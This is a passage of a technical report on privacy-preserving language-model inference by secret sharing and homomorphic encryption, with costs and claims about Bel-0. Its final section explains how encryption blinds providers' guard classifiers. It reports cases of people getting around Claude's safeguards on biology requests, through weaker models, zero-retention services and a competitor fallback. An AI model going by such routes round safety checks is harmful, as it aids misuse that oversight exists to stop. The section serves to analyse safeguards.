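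Suppose again that the modulus is 100 and two servers hold the number 7 as the shares 62 and 45. They also hold the number 5 as the shares 81 and 24. To add the two numbers, each server adds its own two shares. The first gets 143, which is 43 modulo 100, and the second gets 69. These results add up to 112, or 12 modulo 100, and neither server has sent a message. Multiplying a shared number by one that both servers know is just as easy, since each server multiplies its own share by the known number.

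The product of two shared numbers is harder:

$$(x_1 + x_2)(y_1 + y_2) = x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1 + x_2y_2$$

The two middle terms each combine a share from one server with a share from the other. In 1991 Donald Beaver proposed a way round this. Before the computation starts, the servers receive shares of a triple, which consists of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$. Each server subtracts its share of $a$ from its share of $x$, does the same with $b$ and $y$, and sends both results to the other. Both servers then know $x - a$ and $y - b$, and they can use the identity

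$$xy = c + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b)$$

With the triple (3, 4, 12), the differences for 7 and 5 are 7 − 3 = 4 and 5 − 4 = 1, and the product is 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35. The calculation in shares goes as follows.

| Value | First server | Second server | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| $y$ | 81 | 24 | 5 |
| $a$ | 20 | 83 | 3 |
| $b$ | 57 | 47 | 4 |
| $c$ | 39 | 73 | 12 |
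| $x - a$, which both servers learn | 42 | 62 | 4 |
| $y - b$, which both servers learn | 24 | 77 | 1 |
| $xy$ | 91 | 44 | 35 |

The first server computes its share of the product as 39 + 4 × 57 + 1 × 20 + 4 = 291, which is 91 modulo 100. The second computes its share as 73 + 4 × 47 + 1 × 83 = 344, which is 44 modulo 100. It leaves out the final 4 because only one server may add it.

The opened differences reveal nothing about the 7 and the 5, because every possible $x$ gives a difference of 4 for some $a$, and all values of $a$ are equally likely. This holds only if the servers use each triple once. If they masked two inputs with the same $a$, the gap between the opened numbers would equal the gap between the inputs. A long computation therefore needs many triples. A third party can supply them, or the two servers can make them jointly, for example by oblivious transfer, in which one party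 receives one of several messages without the sender learning which.

Real systems use a much larger modulus and store fractions as scaled integers. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a modulus of $2^{43}$, with 13 bits after the binary point. A product has 26 bits after the point, so the parties need a further protocol to cut it back to 13. Each 43-bit number takes six bytes to send. To multiply, the two parties open two differences, and each sends its share of both, for a total of 24 bytes.

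At that rate, multiplying matrices one pair of numbers at a time would require a lot of communication. BERT-base, the small model used to test many of these systems, has vectors of 768 numbers. Multiplying the vectors for 128 tokens by a 768 by 768 weight matrix would take 75 million multiplications, or 1.8 gigabytes of traffic. Servers avoid this by using triples of whole matrices. They open the two masked matrices once, which takes about 8 megabytes, and do the rest locally. If both servers hold the weights in plaintext, they can compute the product without exchanging messages.

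### Comparisons, softmax and activation functions

Comparisons have no such shortcut. Suppose the numbers from 0 to 49 stand for themselves and those from 50 to 99 stand for negative numbers, so that 93 means −7. The shares of 7 are 62 and 45, and the shares of −7 could be 62 and 31, so the first server can't determine the sign from its share. The sign depends on the sum of the two shares. In a computer, it is the top bit of that sum, which depends on the carries from all the bits below. The servers have to compute these carries together, through many small operations on shared bits.

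Softmax needs a long chain of such steps. MPC can find the largest score in each row exactly, but for 128 scores this takes seven levels of pairwise comparisons. Zhu and colleagues count 18 rounds for the softmax in BumbleBee, a 2025 protocol between a user's device and a server. Seven of these rounds find the maximum, six compute the exponential by repeated squaring, and the other five cover a further comparison, a selection, the division and rescaling. The actual number of exchanges is probably higher, because they count each level of comparisons as one round, and a comparison usually takes several.

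Activation functions need fewer rounds but involve more numbers. BERT uses GELU, a smooth curve that is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. EncFormer uses an approximation from BOLT, an earlier system. The approximation returns 0 below −2.7, the input above 2.7, and a polynomial of degree four in between. The parties compare each number with −2.7, 0 and 2.7, then select the right result without learning which one it is. For 128 tokens, a layer of BERT-base has 393,216 of these numbers and so needs almost 1.2 million comparisons. Unlike computation under CKKS, this method handles unexpectedly large inputs safely, because they fall into one of the outer ranges.

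Close approximations can also save the provider from having to retrain the model. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) approximates GELU and softmax closely enough that a model keeps about the same accuracy without fine-tuning, which was not possible with earlier systems. PUMA could run LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, but took around five minutes per token.

### Splitting a function instead of a number

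Function secret sharing moves most of the work of a comparison into a preprocessing phase, before the prompt arrives. Suppose the two servers need to test whether a shared $x$ is negative, with help from a dealer they both trust. The dealer draws a random mask, say 58, and gives each server a share of it. It then makes a list with one entry for each possible value of $x + 58$ modulo 100. Entry 65, for instance, is "not negative" because 65 − 58 = 7. The dealer splits every entry into two random-looking bits and gives each server one of the two resulting lists.

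When the real $x$ arrives, each server adds its share of the mask to its share of $x$, and they exchange the results. If $x$ is 7, both learn the masked value 65. Each looks up entry 65 in its own list, and the two bits they find are shares of the answer. The comparison takes one exchange, and neither server learns $x$, the mask or the answer.

For 43-bit numbers, such a list would have almost nine trillion entries. Function secret sharing compresses it into a short key from which a server can compute any single entry. The key's length grows with the number of bits in $x$, not with the number of possible values.

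SIGMA (Gupta et al., 2024) uses this method to run transformers on GPUs, with a separate hand-built protocol for each nonlinear function. FuseFSS (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) replaces these protocols with a compiler that describes each function as a set of intervals, each with a low-degree polynomial. The servers open the masked input and make two evaluations with their keys. One returns shares of all the yes-or-no results the function needs, and the other returns shares of the coefficients for the interval that contains the input. A few Beaver multiplications then complete the computation. On BERT and GPT-style models, FuseFSS sends 9 to 16 per cent less data than SIGMA once the prompt has arrived, and its keys are 20 to 24 per cent smaller.

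The method's main drawback is its keys, which, like Beaver triples, can be used only once. SIGMA needs 255 gigabytes of keys for a single query to a 7-billion-parameter model and 419 gigabytes for a 13-billion-parameter model, according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026). The smaller model's weights take up about 14 gigabytes in 16-bit format. If FuseFSS's savings carried over to that model, the keys would still take up about 200 gigabytes. The servers also exchange 12 to 19 gigabytes during the query.

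### Who the parties are

If the user's device and the provider's server are the only two parties, collusion can't expose the prompt. The provider keeps the weights in plaintext on its server. The user learns the answer and usually the model's architecture, but not the weights. This suits a company with a proprietary model, but all the traffic passes through the user's device, and BumbleBee sends 5.6 gigabytes for each token it generates with a 7-billion-parameter model.

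Users with ordinary connections would do better to send shares of their prompt to two or three servers, which run the model for them. PUMA uses three servers. It splits each number into three shares and gives each server two of them, which makes multiplication more efficient. The product of two numbers with three shares each has nine terms, and for every term at least one server holds both factors. Each server adds up three of the terms and sends one masked number to a neighbour, so no Beaver triple is needed. The model's owner can split the weights in the same way, so that no single server can read them either. But any two of the three servers together hold all the shares, so they could recover both the prompt and the weights. With two servers and ordinary sharing, both would have to cooperate to do this.

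PUMA sends 2.1 gigabytes per token, or about 66 megabytes for each of the model's 32 layers, compared with about 175 megabytes per layer for BumbleBee. Part of the difference comes from PUMA's third server, but this setup requires users to trust that the servers don't collude. Such differences in setup are common. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had results that could be compared directly.

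SIGMA and FuseFSS use two servers and a dealer. The dealer takes no part once the prompt has arrived and never receives a share of it. But the dealer knows every mask and both servers learn every masked value, so the dealer and either server could together recover the prompt. The two servers could also recover it together. Ma and colleagues treat the dealer as an abstract source of keys, but a real service would have to find an organisation to act as dealer or have the two servers generate the keys jointly. They also assume by default that the weights are public, which works for an openly released model. A company with a secret model would have to split its weights into secret shares for the two servers. Their method allows this, but the servers would then have to exchange messages to multiply by the weights.

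### Combining MPC with homomorphic encryption

CKKS can compute matrix products without any messages between the parties, but MPC is better suited to nonlinear functions, so hybrid systems switch between the two within each layer. In EncFormer, the user's device holds the CKKS secret key and the server holds the weights. The server computes queries, keys, values and attention scores on ciphertexts, then has to convert the encrypted scores into shares.

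Suppose a score is 7 and the modulus is 100 again. The server draws a random mask, say 55, adds it to the encrypted score and sends the result to the device. The device decrypts the result and gets 62, from which it can learn nothing about the score. It keeps 62 as its share, and the server keeps −55, which is 45 modulo 100. The two shares add up to 7 modulo 100, so the device and server can now run softmax on them under MPC. To turn the output back into a ciphertext, the device encrypts its share of the output and sends it to the server, which adds its own share.

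That ciphertext is new, so it has all the levels the next matrix products need, and EncFormer never needs to bootstrap. THOR, which uses only homomorphic encryption, bootstraps eight times per layer on the same model. EncFormer makes the switch four times per layer, for softmax, GELU and the two normalisations. A CKKS slot can hold a complex number, so EncFormer halves the number of ciphertexts by storing two vectors in each, one in the real parts and one in the imaginary parts.

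Zhu and colleagues reduce the number of rounds further by changing the functions. They replace softmax with $(x + c)^5 / R$, where $c$ and $R$ are fixed constants. This requires three successive multiplications, for the second, fourth and fifth powers, but avoids the maximum and division in softmax. Their normalisation subtracts the mean and then multiplies by a constant instead of dividing by the standard deviation. The two parties can do both steps on their own shares without exchanging messages.

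The table compares EncFormer with BOLT and BLB, two earlier hybrids, on BERT-base with 128 tokens. The traffic is each system's total divided by the model's 12 layers, excluding the ciphertexts that the parties exchange when they switch methods.

| System | Rounds for softmax | Rounds for GELU | Rounds for both normalisations | Total rounds per layer | Traffic per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
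| BOLT (2024) | 6 | 4 | 8 | 18 | 5.3 GB |
| BLB (2025) | 18 | 4 | 8 | 30 | 0.25 GB |
| EncFormer (2026) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0.18 GB |

Zhu and colleagues worked out the number of rounds for BOLT and BLB from the published protocols. Their count for BOLT is probably too low, because the six rounds it includes for softmax seem to cover only the search for the maximum, and only among 64 scores instead of 128. Even so, more rounds don't always mean more data, since BLB needs more rounds than BOLT but sends about a twentieth as much data.

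Comparisons probably account for much of what EncFormer still sends. At 24 bytes each, the three multiplications in its softmax would take only about 14 of the 180 megabytes it sends per layer. For GELU, the server computes the polynomials under CKKS beforehand, so MPC handles only comparisons and selections.

Switching between the two methods takes more traffic than Zhu and colleagues estimate. They put it at 0.21 gigabytes for the whole model, assuming that each of the 72 ciphertexts per layer takes up 256 kilobytes. But their estimates of network delay imply about one megabyte per ciphertext, even after the server has shrunk it as far as it can. At that size, switching would add at least 0.9 gigabytes to the 2.2 gigabytes in the rest of the protocol.

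Using the substitute functions also means retraining the model for each task, and accuracy falls slightly. On BERT-base, it fell from 92.4 to 91.8 per cent in a test of whether film reviews are positive, and from 72.6 to 70.0 per cent in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Retraining is practical for a classifier that does one job, but it is much less clear how to do it for a chatbot, which has no single task to train on.

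### Choosing an expert without revealing it

Mixture-of-experts models are a problem for hybrids as well as for pure homomorphic encryption, because the choice of expert reveals something about the text. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids both this leak and the computation needed to run every expert.

The user's device and the server first use MPC to find the expert with the highest score. Each ends up with a share of a list that has a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for each of the others. The device encrypts its share, and the server adds its own to get the whole list in encrypted form. The server then multiplies each expert's weights by the matching entry and adds up the results. If the same position in three experts' weight matrices holds 2, 5 and 9 and the encrypted list is (0, 1, 0), the sum is 0 × 2 + 1 × 5 + 0 × 9 = 5. The server now has the chosen expert's weights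 in encrypted form and doesn't know which expert they came from. It runs only this expert on the encrypted input.

Because the weights are now encrypted, the three matrix products inside the expert multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, which takes more computation than multiplying by plaintext weights. But the parties run the interactive steps, such as GELU, for only one expert instead of all of them. Shen and colleagues report 1.8 to 7.1 times less communication than the best earlier protocols. When they made a model 63 times larger by adding experts, it took only 15.2 times as long to run.

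With this method, the server still has to multiply every expert's weights by an encrypted number, so computation grows with the number of experts, although this step needs no messages. The method also selects only one expert per token. A model that uses eight experts per token would need eight encrypted sets of weights and eight evaluations.

SecureRouter, from the University of Central Florida, chooses between whole models. A small router running under MPC sends easy queries to the smaller models in a pool that ranges from 4.4 million to 340 million parameters. Help Net Security's *Researchers build an encrypted routing layer for private AI inference* reports that the router adds about 4 seconds and 1.86 gigabytes of traffic, roughly as much as running the smallest model. On average, queries finished 1.95 times faster than in a system that always used a large model.

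According to the article, the routing decision never appears in plaintext, but the servers could probably infer it from memory use. The smallest model needs 38 megabytes and the largest about 3,100, so a server that runs only the chosen model should be able to tell them apart. That would reveal roughly how difficult the query was. SecMoE avoids this problem because its experts are all the same size.

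### When a party breaks the protocol

Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 55, including EncFormer, FuseFSS and SecMoE, offer only semi-honest security. When the servers multiply 7 by 5, for example, a dishonest first server could report its share of the product as 1 instead of 91. The user would then add 1 and 44 and get 45 instead of 35, with no way to notice the error. Altered messages can also put private data at risk, including the provider's weights if the user is the dishonest party.

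Protocols with malicious security usually prevent this by attaching a tag to every shared value. The tag is the value multiplied by a secret key that no single party knows, and the parties hold the tag as shares too. To avoid detection, a server that adds 10 to its share of a value would have to add 10 times the key to its share of the tag, but it could only guess the key. The parties check the tags before releasing the answer and stop if any is wrong.

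Each multiplication then must produce a new tag as well as a new value, so the work on shares roughly doubles, and the parties need more preprocessing. Das and colleagues call the overhead substantial. It is hard to say how large the overhead is for a big language model, because only four of the 62 systems offer malicious security.

Even under malicious security, each party chooses its own input, so a provider could follow the protocol while running a cheaper model than the one it promised.

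### Shuffled and masked hidden states

Some proposals avoid most of this overhead by letting the server compute on the model's actual hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, after shuffling their entries or disguising them with a fixed mask. Others run the first layers on the user's device and send the resulting vectors to the server. These schemes are less secure than MPC. A shuffled hidden state still depends on the prompt, so an attacker can try to recover the prompt from it, whereas a single MPC share is uniformly random whatever the prompt is. Das and colleagues report attacks on such schemes that reconstructed users' inputs from intermediate vectors and recovered weights that shuffling was supposed to hide.

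*SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) hides prompts among decoys instead. If a user asks for restaurants in Britain, an intermediary adds the same question about other countries, shuffles these prompts with other users' requests, and sends them all to the provider. The intermediary can read the general question but not the country, which the user has encrypted for the provider. The provider reads every prompt, real or decoy, in plaintext. The method works with any model and needs no MPC protocol for the model itself, but it protects only the details that users mark as private, and only if the provider and the intermediary do not collude.

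## Speed, price and memory of encrypted inference

A language model takes less time per token to read a prompt than to generate an answer, because it can process the prompt's tokens together but generates the answer one token at a time. CryptoLab's version of Llama-2-7B takes 85 seconds to read 128 encrypted tokens, or 0.66 seconds each, but 33 seconds to generate each token. A published time for reading or generating therefore gives little idea of how long the other takes.

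The table's times for THEMIS and Cachemir are the time for one layer multiplied by 32, the number of layers in Llama-3-8B. CryptoLab's figures are consistent with the same calculation. For SIGMA and EncFormer, the table gives only the time needed to send data over the network, assuming 10 gigabits per second between SIGMA's servers and 1 gigabit per second between a user's device and EncFormer's server.

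| System | Method and hardware | Model | Prompt | Time to first token | Time per further token | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | MPC, three servers | LLaMA-7B | 8 tokens | 200 s | 164 s | 1.8 GB, then 2.1 GB per token |
| SIGMA (2024) | MPC, two servers and a dealer | 7 to 13 billion parameters | One query | At least 10 to 15 s | — | 12 to 19 GB |
| EncFormer (2026) | MPC and FHE, device and server | BERT-base | 128 tokens | At least 18 s for the whole run | Generates no text | At least 2.2 GB |
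| THOR (2025) | FHE, one A100 | BERT-base | 128 tokens | 602 s for the whole run | Generates no text | Encrypted input and result |
| THEMIS (2026) | FHE, one H100 | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | 356 s | — | Encrypted prompt and answer |
| Cachemir (2026) | FHE, one A100 | Llama-3-8B | — | — | 97 s | Encrypted prompt and answer |
| CryptoLab (2026) | FHE, eight RTX 4090s | Llama-2-7B | 4,096 tokens, the last 128 encrypted | 85 s | 33 s | Encrypted prompt and answer |
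| Bel-0 (November 2026) | FHE, eight B200s | Llama 3.1 8B | 128 tokens | 4.8 s | 0.6 s | 0.5 MB, then 9 kB per token |

PUMA's times are shorter than the round figure of five minutes per token that Dong and colleagues gave, but they are for a prompt of eight tokens.

Under MPC, the network sets a minimum time that faster chips can't reduce. BumbleBee's 5.6 gigabytes per token would take 45 seconds to send on a 1-gigabit connection and seven and a half minutes on a 100-megabit one. Homomorphic encryption needs so little traffic that an ordinary home connection is enough, and nearly all the delay comes from computation.

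### Bel-0

Bel-0 is by far the fastest system in the table and the only one the public can try. It runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 1.7 tokens per second, according to *Current limitations*, a chapter of Belfort's white paper. The launch announcement rounds this up to two. A 100-token answer takes about a minute. In *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, Faisal (2026) puts this at roughly 70 times as long as the same model needs without encryption.

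An enclave slows a model down far less. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, measured how much enclaves increased the delay between tokens on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The increase was about 1 per cent with software designed for enclaves. With other software, it was about 30 per cent when computation was the bottleneck and over 100 per cent when the GPU handled few requests at once.

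Bel-0's server also chooses each token under encryption, a step that Cachemir's and CryptoLab's timings leave out. If Belfort's figures are right, the company has solved, for short texts, a problem that Lim and colleagues had called open.

Bel-0 can handle only very short texts. A prompt can have at most 128 tokens, or about 100 English words, and the prompt and answer together can have at most 513. A full-length prompt therefore leaves room for 385 tokens of answer. De Poorter recommends the preview for summarising and classifying documents, but only a single paragraph would fit in the prompt. Bel-0 also keeps no history, so it answers a follow-up question without access to the earlier exchange. To allow longer texts, Belfort would have to split the prompt and the KV cache across several ciphertexts, adapt attention to work across them, and readjust the precision of its algorithms.

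Encryption rarely changes which token the model chooses. Faisal reports that in a test on 1,000 prompts with 304,061 tokens, Bel-0 chose a different token from the unencrypted model in 0.028 per cent of cases, or about 85 times. At this rate, roughly one 500-token answer in eight would contain at least one different token. Everything after that token could then differ, though the new answer might be just as good. The figures come from Belfort, and the test did not cover prompts longer than the preview accepts.

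### One key for everybody

The public demo does not provide the privacy it is meant to demonstrate, because all its users share one secret key. Belfort can read the conversations. Anyone else who obtains a ciphertext from the demo can also decrypt it, as Belfort acknowledges, because the white paper's appendix gives the seed from which the company generated the key. The launch announcement nevertheless states that only the user holds the key. On the demo page, Belfort invites people to ask "what you'd never tell the cloud" but also warns them not to submit real sensitive data.

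Each user's secret key would need its own set of evaluation keys, about 45 gigabytes. Besides the hour needed to generate the keys, uploading them at 100 megabits per second would take another hour. A user needs to upload them only once, whereas SIGMA needs new keys for every query. A service with a million users would have to store 45 petabytes of keys. Belfort reports that testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys, so the method does not require the shared key used in the demo.

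Even with individual keys, Bel-0 would not prove that the server ran the right model.

### Was Bel-0 the first?

De Poorter calls Bel-0 "the first large language model that runs entirely on encrypted data". Other companies made similar claims earlier. In September 2025, the chip company Cornami (2025) announced that it and the South Korean company DESILO had deployed a language model based on homomorphic encryption. In July 2026, DESILO (2026) described THOR as the world's first framework to run all of a language model's inference on encrypted data.

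THOR runs BERT, which can classify text but isn't built to write it. De Castro and colleagues ran GPT-2, which writes text, but they measured only a single forward pass. CryptoLab's system leaves most of the prompt unencrypted. None of these systems does everything that Bel-0 does.

The harder case is Sylph, an academic prototype that generates 0.083 tokens per second, or one every 12 seconds, according to Faisal. This figure fits Belfort's claim to be 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. If Sylph also chooses its tokens under encryption, it did the same thing as Bel-0 earlier, but more slowly. Belfort has stronger support for two narrower claims. Bel-0 appears to be the first encrypted model of this size that anyone can try, and the first to generate more than one token per second.

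### The price of an answer

Bel-0's eight GPUs produce 6,120 tokens an hour and serve one user at a time. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.2 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a B200 at $1.73 an hour for a large cloud company that owns its chips. At that price per GPU, the demo produces about 440 tokens per dollar. GMI Cloud's *b200 vs h100 inference cost at scale* lists rental prices from $4.00 an hour, at which the demo produces about 190 tokens per dollar.

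Faisal gives a figure of 2,800 tokens per dollar, but this is Belfort's estimate for a planned service in which several users would share one B200. The existing demo does not allow sharing, and its figure is 440.

| Basis | Tokens per dollar | Price of a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bel-0 demo, owned GPUs | 440 | $1.13 |
| Bel-0 demo, rented GPUs | 190 | $2.61 |
| Belfort's estimate for shared GPUs | 2,800 | $0.18 |
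| Same model without encryption | 5.6 million | $0.00009 |

Reading the prompt adds two to four cents in the demo. All these prices assume that the GPUs are never idle.

Faisal writes that Bel-0 costs more than 600 times as much as an ordinary model, but the figures in the same sentence, 2,800 tokens per dollar for Bel-0 and 5.6 million for an ordinary model, imply a factor of 2,000. For the current demo, the factor is closer to 13,000, if the unencrypted figure assumes a similar price for GPUs.

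Belfort's figure for the unencrypted model looks reasonable. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* gives a cost of $0.07 per million tokens on a B200, or about 14 million tokens per dollar, for a model almost nine times as large. The two figures aren't directly comparable because SemiAnalysis' count includes prompt tokens, which are cheaper to process. But the comparison gives no reason to think Belfort's figure is off by a large factor in either direction.

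Bel-0 is 70 times slower than the ordinary model but thousands of times more expensive, because an ordinary server handles many users at once on the same GPUs. Belfort hopes to serve many users at once too. If a B200 costs $1.73 an hour, Belfort's estimate means that one would produce 1.3 tokens per second in total, compared with 0.2 per GPU in the demo.

Individual keys could make such a gain harder to achieve. The server can't combine ciphertexts made under different secret keys, so it can't pack two users' tokens into one ciphertext. The GPU also needs access to each user's evaluation keys, and four sets would fill the roughly 180 gigabytes of memory on a B200, leaving no room for the model. Belfort plans to issue keys to "each user or organization". Colleagues who shared an organisation's key would avoid both problems, but they could decrypt one another's prompts if they obtained the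 ciphertexts.

### Why published speed-ups cannot be multiplied

Published speed-ups can rarely be combined into a long-term trend. If system B is five times faster than A, and C is five times faster than B, we can infer that C is 25 times faster than A only if B is the same program in both comparisons, doing the same work on the same hardware. Das and colleagues' comparison of 62 systems showed that this condition almost never holds.

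Fan and colleagues found THEMIS 5.5 times faster than a version of THOR that they had adapted to Llama-3-8B. DESILO reports that THOR itself now takes about two minutes on BERT instead of ten. These gains can't be multiplied to show that THEMIS is 27 times faster than the original THOR, because DESILO sped up THOR and may have closed the gap between the two systems. Both teams may also have removed the same inefficiency. The published figures don't show which system would now be faster on the same model.

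Bel-0's lead over earlier systems also has several causes. It generates a token 56 times faster than CryptoLab's system, but CryptoLab used gaming GPUs and a context eight times as long. CryptoLab's paper cites another system that took 295 seconds to process 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B on eight H100s. Bel-0 processes a prompt of the same length in 4.8 seconds, 61 times faster, but on a newer generation of GPUs. It is impossible to tell from these totals how much of the gain comes from better cryptography.

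To make systems easier to compare, the FHE Benchmarking Suite defines tasks that anyone can reproduce. In July 2026 it adopted THOR as its reference implementation for language models. Shruthi Gorantala of Google, who co-leads the suite, said in DESILO's announcement that differing measurement conditions had prevented systematic comparison. The new benchmark is of limited use for chatbots, however, because its model, BERT, has only about 110 million parameters and processes its input in a single pass, so the benchmark doesn't test the encrypted KV cache or the choice of tokens. De Poorter's announcement says that Belfort "leads every encrypted ML and LLM benchmark" but doesn't name one.

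### What a frontier-size model would need

Llama 3.1 8B is far smaller than frontier models. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar*. Bel-0's figures allow a rough estimate for a model of that size, with a 100,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer.

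Bel-0 uses eight GPUs for 0.59 seconds per generated token, or 4.7 GPU-seconds. Under encryption the server cannot skip the experts a token doesn't use, so all 2.8 trillion parameters take part, 350 times as many as in Bel-0. If GPU time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the larger model would need about 1,650 GPU-seconds per token. This may overstate the time for bootstrapping, which depends more on the length of the vectors than on the number of weights. But it also leaves out the delay from moving data between the hundreds of GPUs that such a model might occupy.

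The long context adds to this. In CryptoLab's system, attention over about 4,000 tokens takes 1.6 times as long as the rest of the layer. If the large model has twice as many layers and vectors twice as long, it needs four times as much computation for attention at the same context length. If that computation also grows in proportion to the context, attention would add about 720 GPU-seconds per token, for a total of roughly 2,400. A fully encrypted context would probably take longer, because most of the tokens in CryptoLab's context are in plaintext.

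At 2,400 GPU-seconds per token, the answer would take 330 GPU-hours and cost about $580 at $1.73 per GPU-hour. Eight GPUs would take almost two days, if the model fitted into their memory. To generate ten tokens per second for one user, the provider would need 24,000 B200s, even if it could divide the work perfectly among them.

Reading the prompt would cost more than writing the answer. Bel-0 takes 0.3 GPU-seconds per prompt token. At 350 times that, a 100,000-token prompt would take 2,900 GPU-hours and cost about $5,000. This excludes the extra attention computation, which grows with the square of the prompt's length. Some of Bel-0's 4.8 seconds may be a fixed delay that doesn't depend on prompt length, in which case these estimates are too high.

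Memory would also be a problem. Cachemir's cache takes about 17 megabytes per token for Llama-3-8B. At four times that size, the cache for 100,000 tokens would need almost 7 terabytes, the memory of 37 B200s. The weights would take 5.6 terabytes in the usual 16-bit format. If the server stored them as ready-to-use polynomials, as many CKKS systems do, each weight would take at least 24 bytes instead of two under Cachemir's encryption parameters, for a total of at least 67 terabytes.

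A provider could lower these figures by giving up some privacy. If the user's device revealed which experts each token needs, and the model used a sixteenth of them, the time spent on the weights would fall from 1,650 to about 100 GPU-seconds per token. Attention would then take most of the time. Users could also encrypt only the last part of the prompt, as in CryptoLab's method, which would remove most of the computation needed to process the prompt. This would suit a question about a public document, but not one about a confidential contract.

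The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Even if it were ten times too high, a single question with a long encrypted context would still cost more than $500.

### Chips and targets

Companies that sell encrypted computing expect large improvements from new hardware and new models. Belfort plans to release Bel-1 in 2027. Faisal describes it as the company's own model, with 27 billion parameters and fewer but wider layers. Fewer layers mean fewer successive multiplications, and wider vectors leave fewer slots empty, so the design addresses two causes of delay. If running time grew in proportion to size, a 27-billion-parameter model would generate 0.5 tokens per second on Bel-0's hardware. Belfort would need to make it 3.4 times faster to match Bel-0, and 20 times faster to reach ten tokens per second.

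THEMIS gained a factor of 5.5 from better layout and reuse of weights, so a factor of 3.4 within a year seems possible, but a factor of 20 would be much harder. Belfort would also need to train its new model or adapt an existing one, and the model would have to be good enough for customers to choose it over one they can run themselves. The company plans to serve several users at once from 2027. It plans 70 billion parameters for its later model, Bel-2, which is still a small fraction of Kimi K3's size.

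Belfort has a financial interest in these forecasts. It raised $6 million in seed funding in 2025, according to Tech.eu's *KU Leuven spinoff Belfort unveils encrypted-compute accelerator and raises $6M* (2025). The European Union is also funding its work on an accelerator chip for homomorphic encryption, according to CORDIS, the EU's research project database. Besides hardware, the company sells software that makes encrypted computing easier to use. In October 2026 it released EML, which runs a customer's own model, written in the PyTorch framework, on encrypted data.

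A dedicated chip can perform the polynomial arithmetic of CKKS with less energy and fewer wasted steps than a GPU, but the fastest proposed designs rely on expensive, advanced manufacturing. A large model also still needs terabytes of memory for its keys, weights and intermediate ciphertexts, so a chip that speeds up only the arithmetic would be idle much of the time while data is loaded.

Some vendors promise more than any published measurement supports. In a brochure for its own chip, Cornami (2025) offers encrypted inference "with no speed compromise". More than a year later, Bel-0 was still 70 times slower than an unencrypted model. DESILO (2026) presents Gentry and Lee's scheme for encrypted matrix arithmetic as the fifth generation of homomorphic encryption, but the announcement gives no timings for a language model. Gentry is chief scientist at Cornami and Lee at DESILO.

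Belfort's target for 2029 is encrypted AI that costs less than running a model in-house. This is easier than matching the price of an ordinary hosted model, because a company pays for its own GPU even when it is idle. If Belfort achieved its estimated 2,800 tokens per dollar, it would match the cost per token of an in-house B200 that ran at full capacity for 43 seconds a day. Encrypted inference would have to become another 20 times cheaper to match a GPU used for a hundredth of the day, and 200 times cheaper to match one used for a tenth of the day.

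## What a provider can no longer inspect

The provider of an ordinary hosted model can block a request while the model is answering it and investigate the account afterwards. Software does the blocking within seconds, while an investigation can take weeks and requires people to read stored text. Under zero data retention, classifiers still check each prompt, but investigators have little text to go back to. Under encrypted inference, the provider has no readable text for blocking or investigation. It still has the model's own refusals and whatever it knows about the account and its traffic.

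### Blocking a request

A guard classifier takes a text as input and returns a score for how likely it is to break the usage policy. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, define the version that checks answers. If $y$ is the answer, $S(y)$ its risk score and $\tau$ a threshold, the filter is

$$G(y) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } S(y) \le \tau \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

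so the user gets either the answer or nothing. A prompt classifier applies the same rule to the prompt before the model runs.

With encrypted inference, the server has only a ciphertext or a share of $y$. These look random whatever the text is, so an ordinary classifier would do no better than chance on them. The server could compute $S(y)$ with the same encrypted arithmetic that runs the model, but the score would also be encrypted, and the server couldn't tell whether it exceeds $\tau$ without a further protocol. Probes, usually small detectors that work on a model's internal values, fail for the same reason.

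Many providers send an answer to the user as the model generates it. An answer classifier can check the text so far every few tokens and stop the reply midway, which helps when a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer. A server running encrypted inference can also stop at any token, but it has no information about the content to help it decide when to stop.

Lowering the threshold on these filters blocks more harmful text but also more ordinary questions about medicine or law. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which moderation by language models caught as few as 43.1 per cent of violations. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, and their own tests include its product.

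Some of the clearest evidence that blocking matters comes from biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. A military research institute was to do the work. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals, all of them with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, models in Anthropic's weakest class, because classifiers block such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. If Anthropic had offered its strongest model under encryption, no classifier would have stopped this researcher from using it.

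The chikungunya request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a service with zero data retention "to hide content". Blocking evidently still worked there, because the platform's developers built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic seems to have learned much of this because the developers also used Claude to write code, through accounts outside the zero-retention service. If all of this traffic had been encrypted, the developers would not have needed a fallback to get past the classifiers, and Anthropic could not have read their code.

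### Investigating an account

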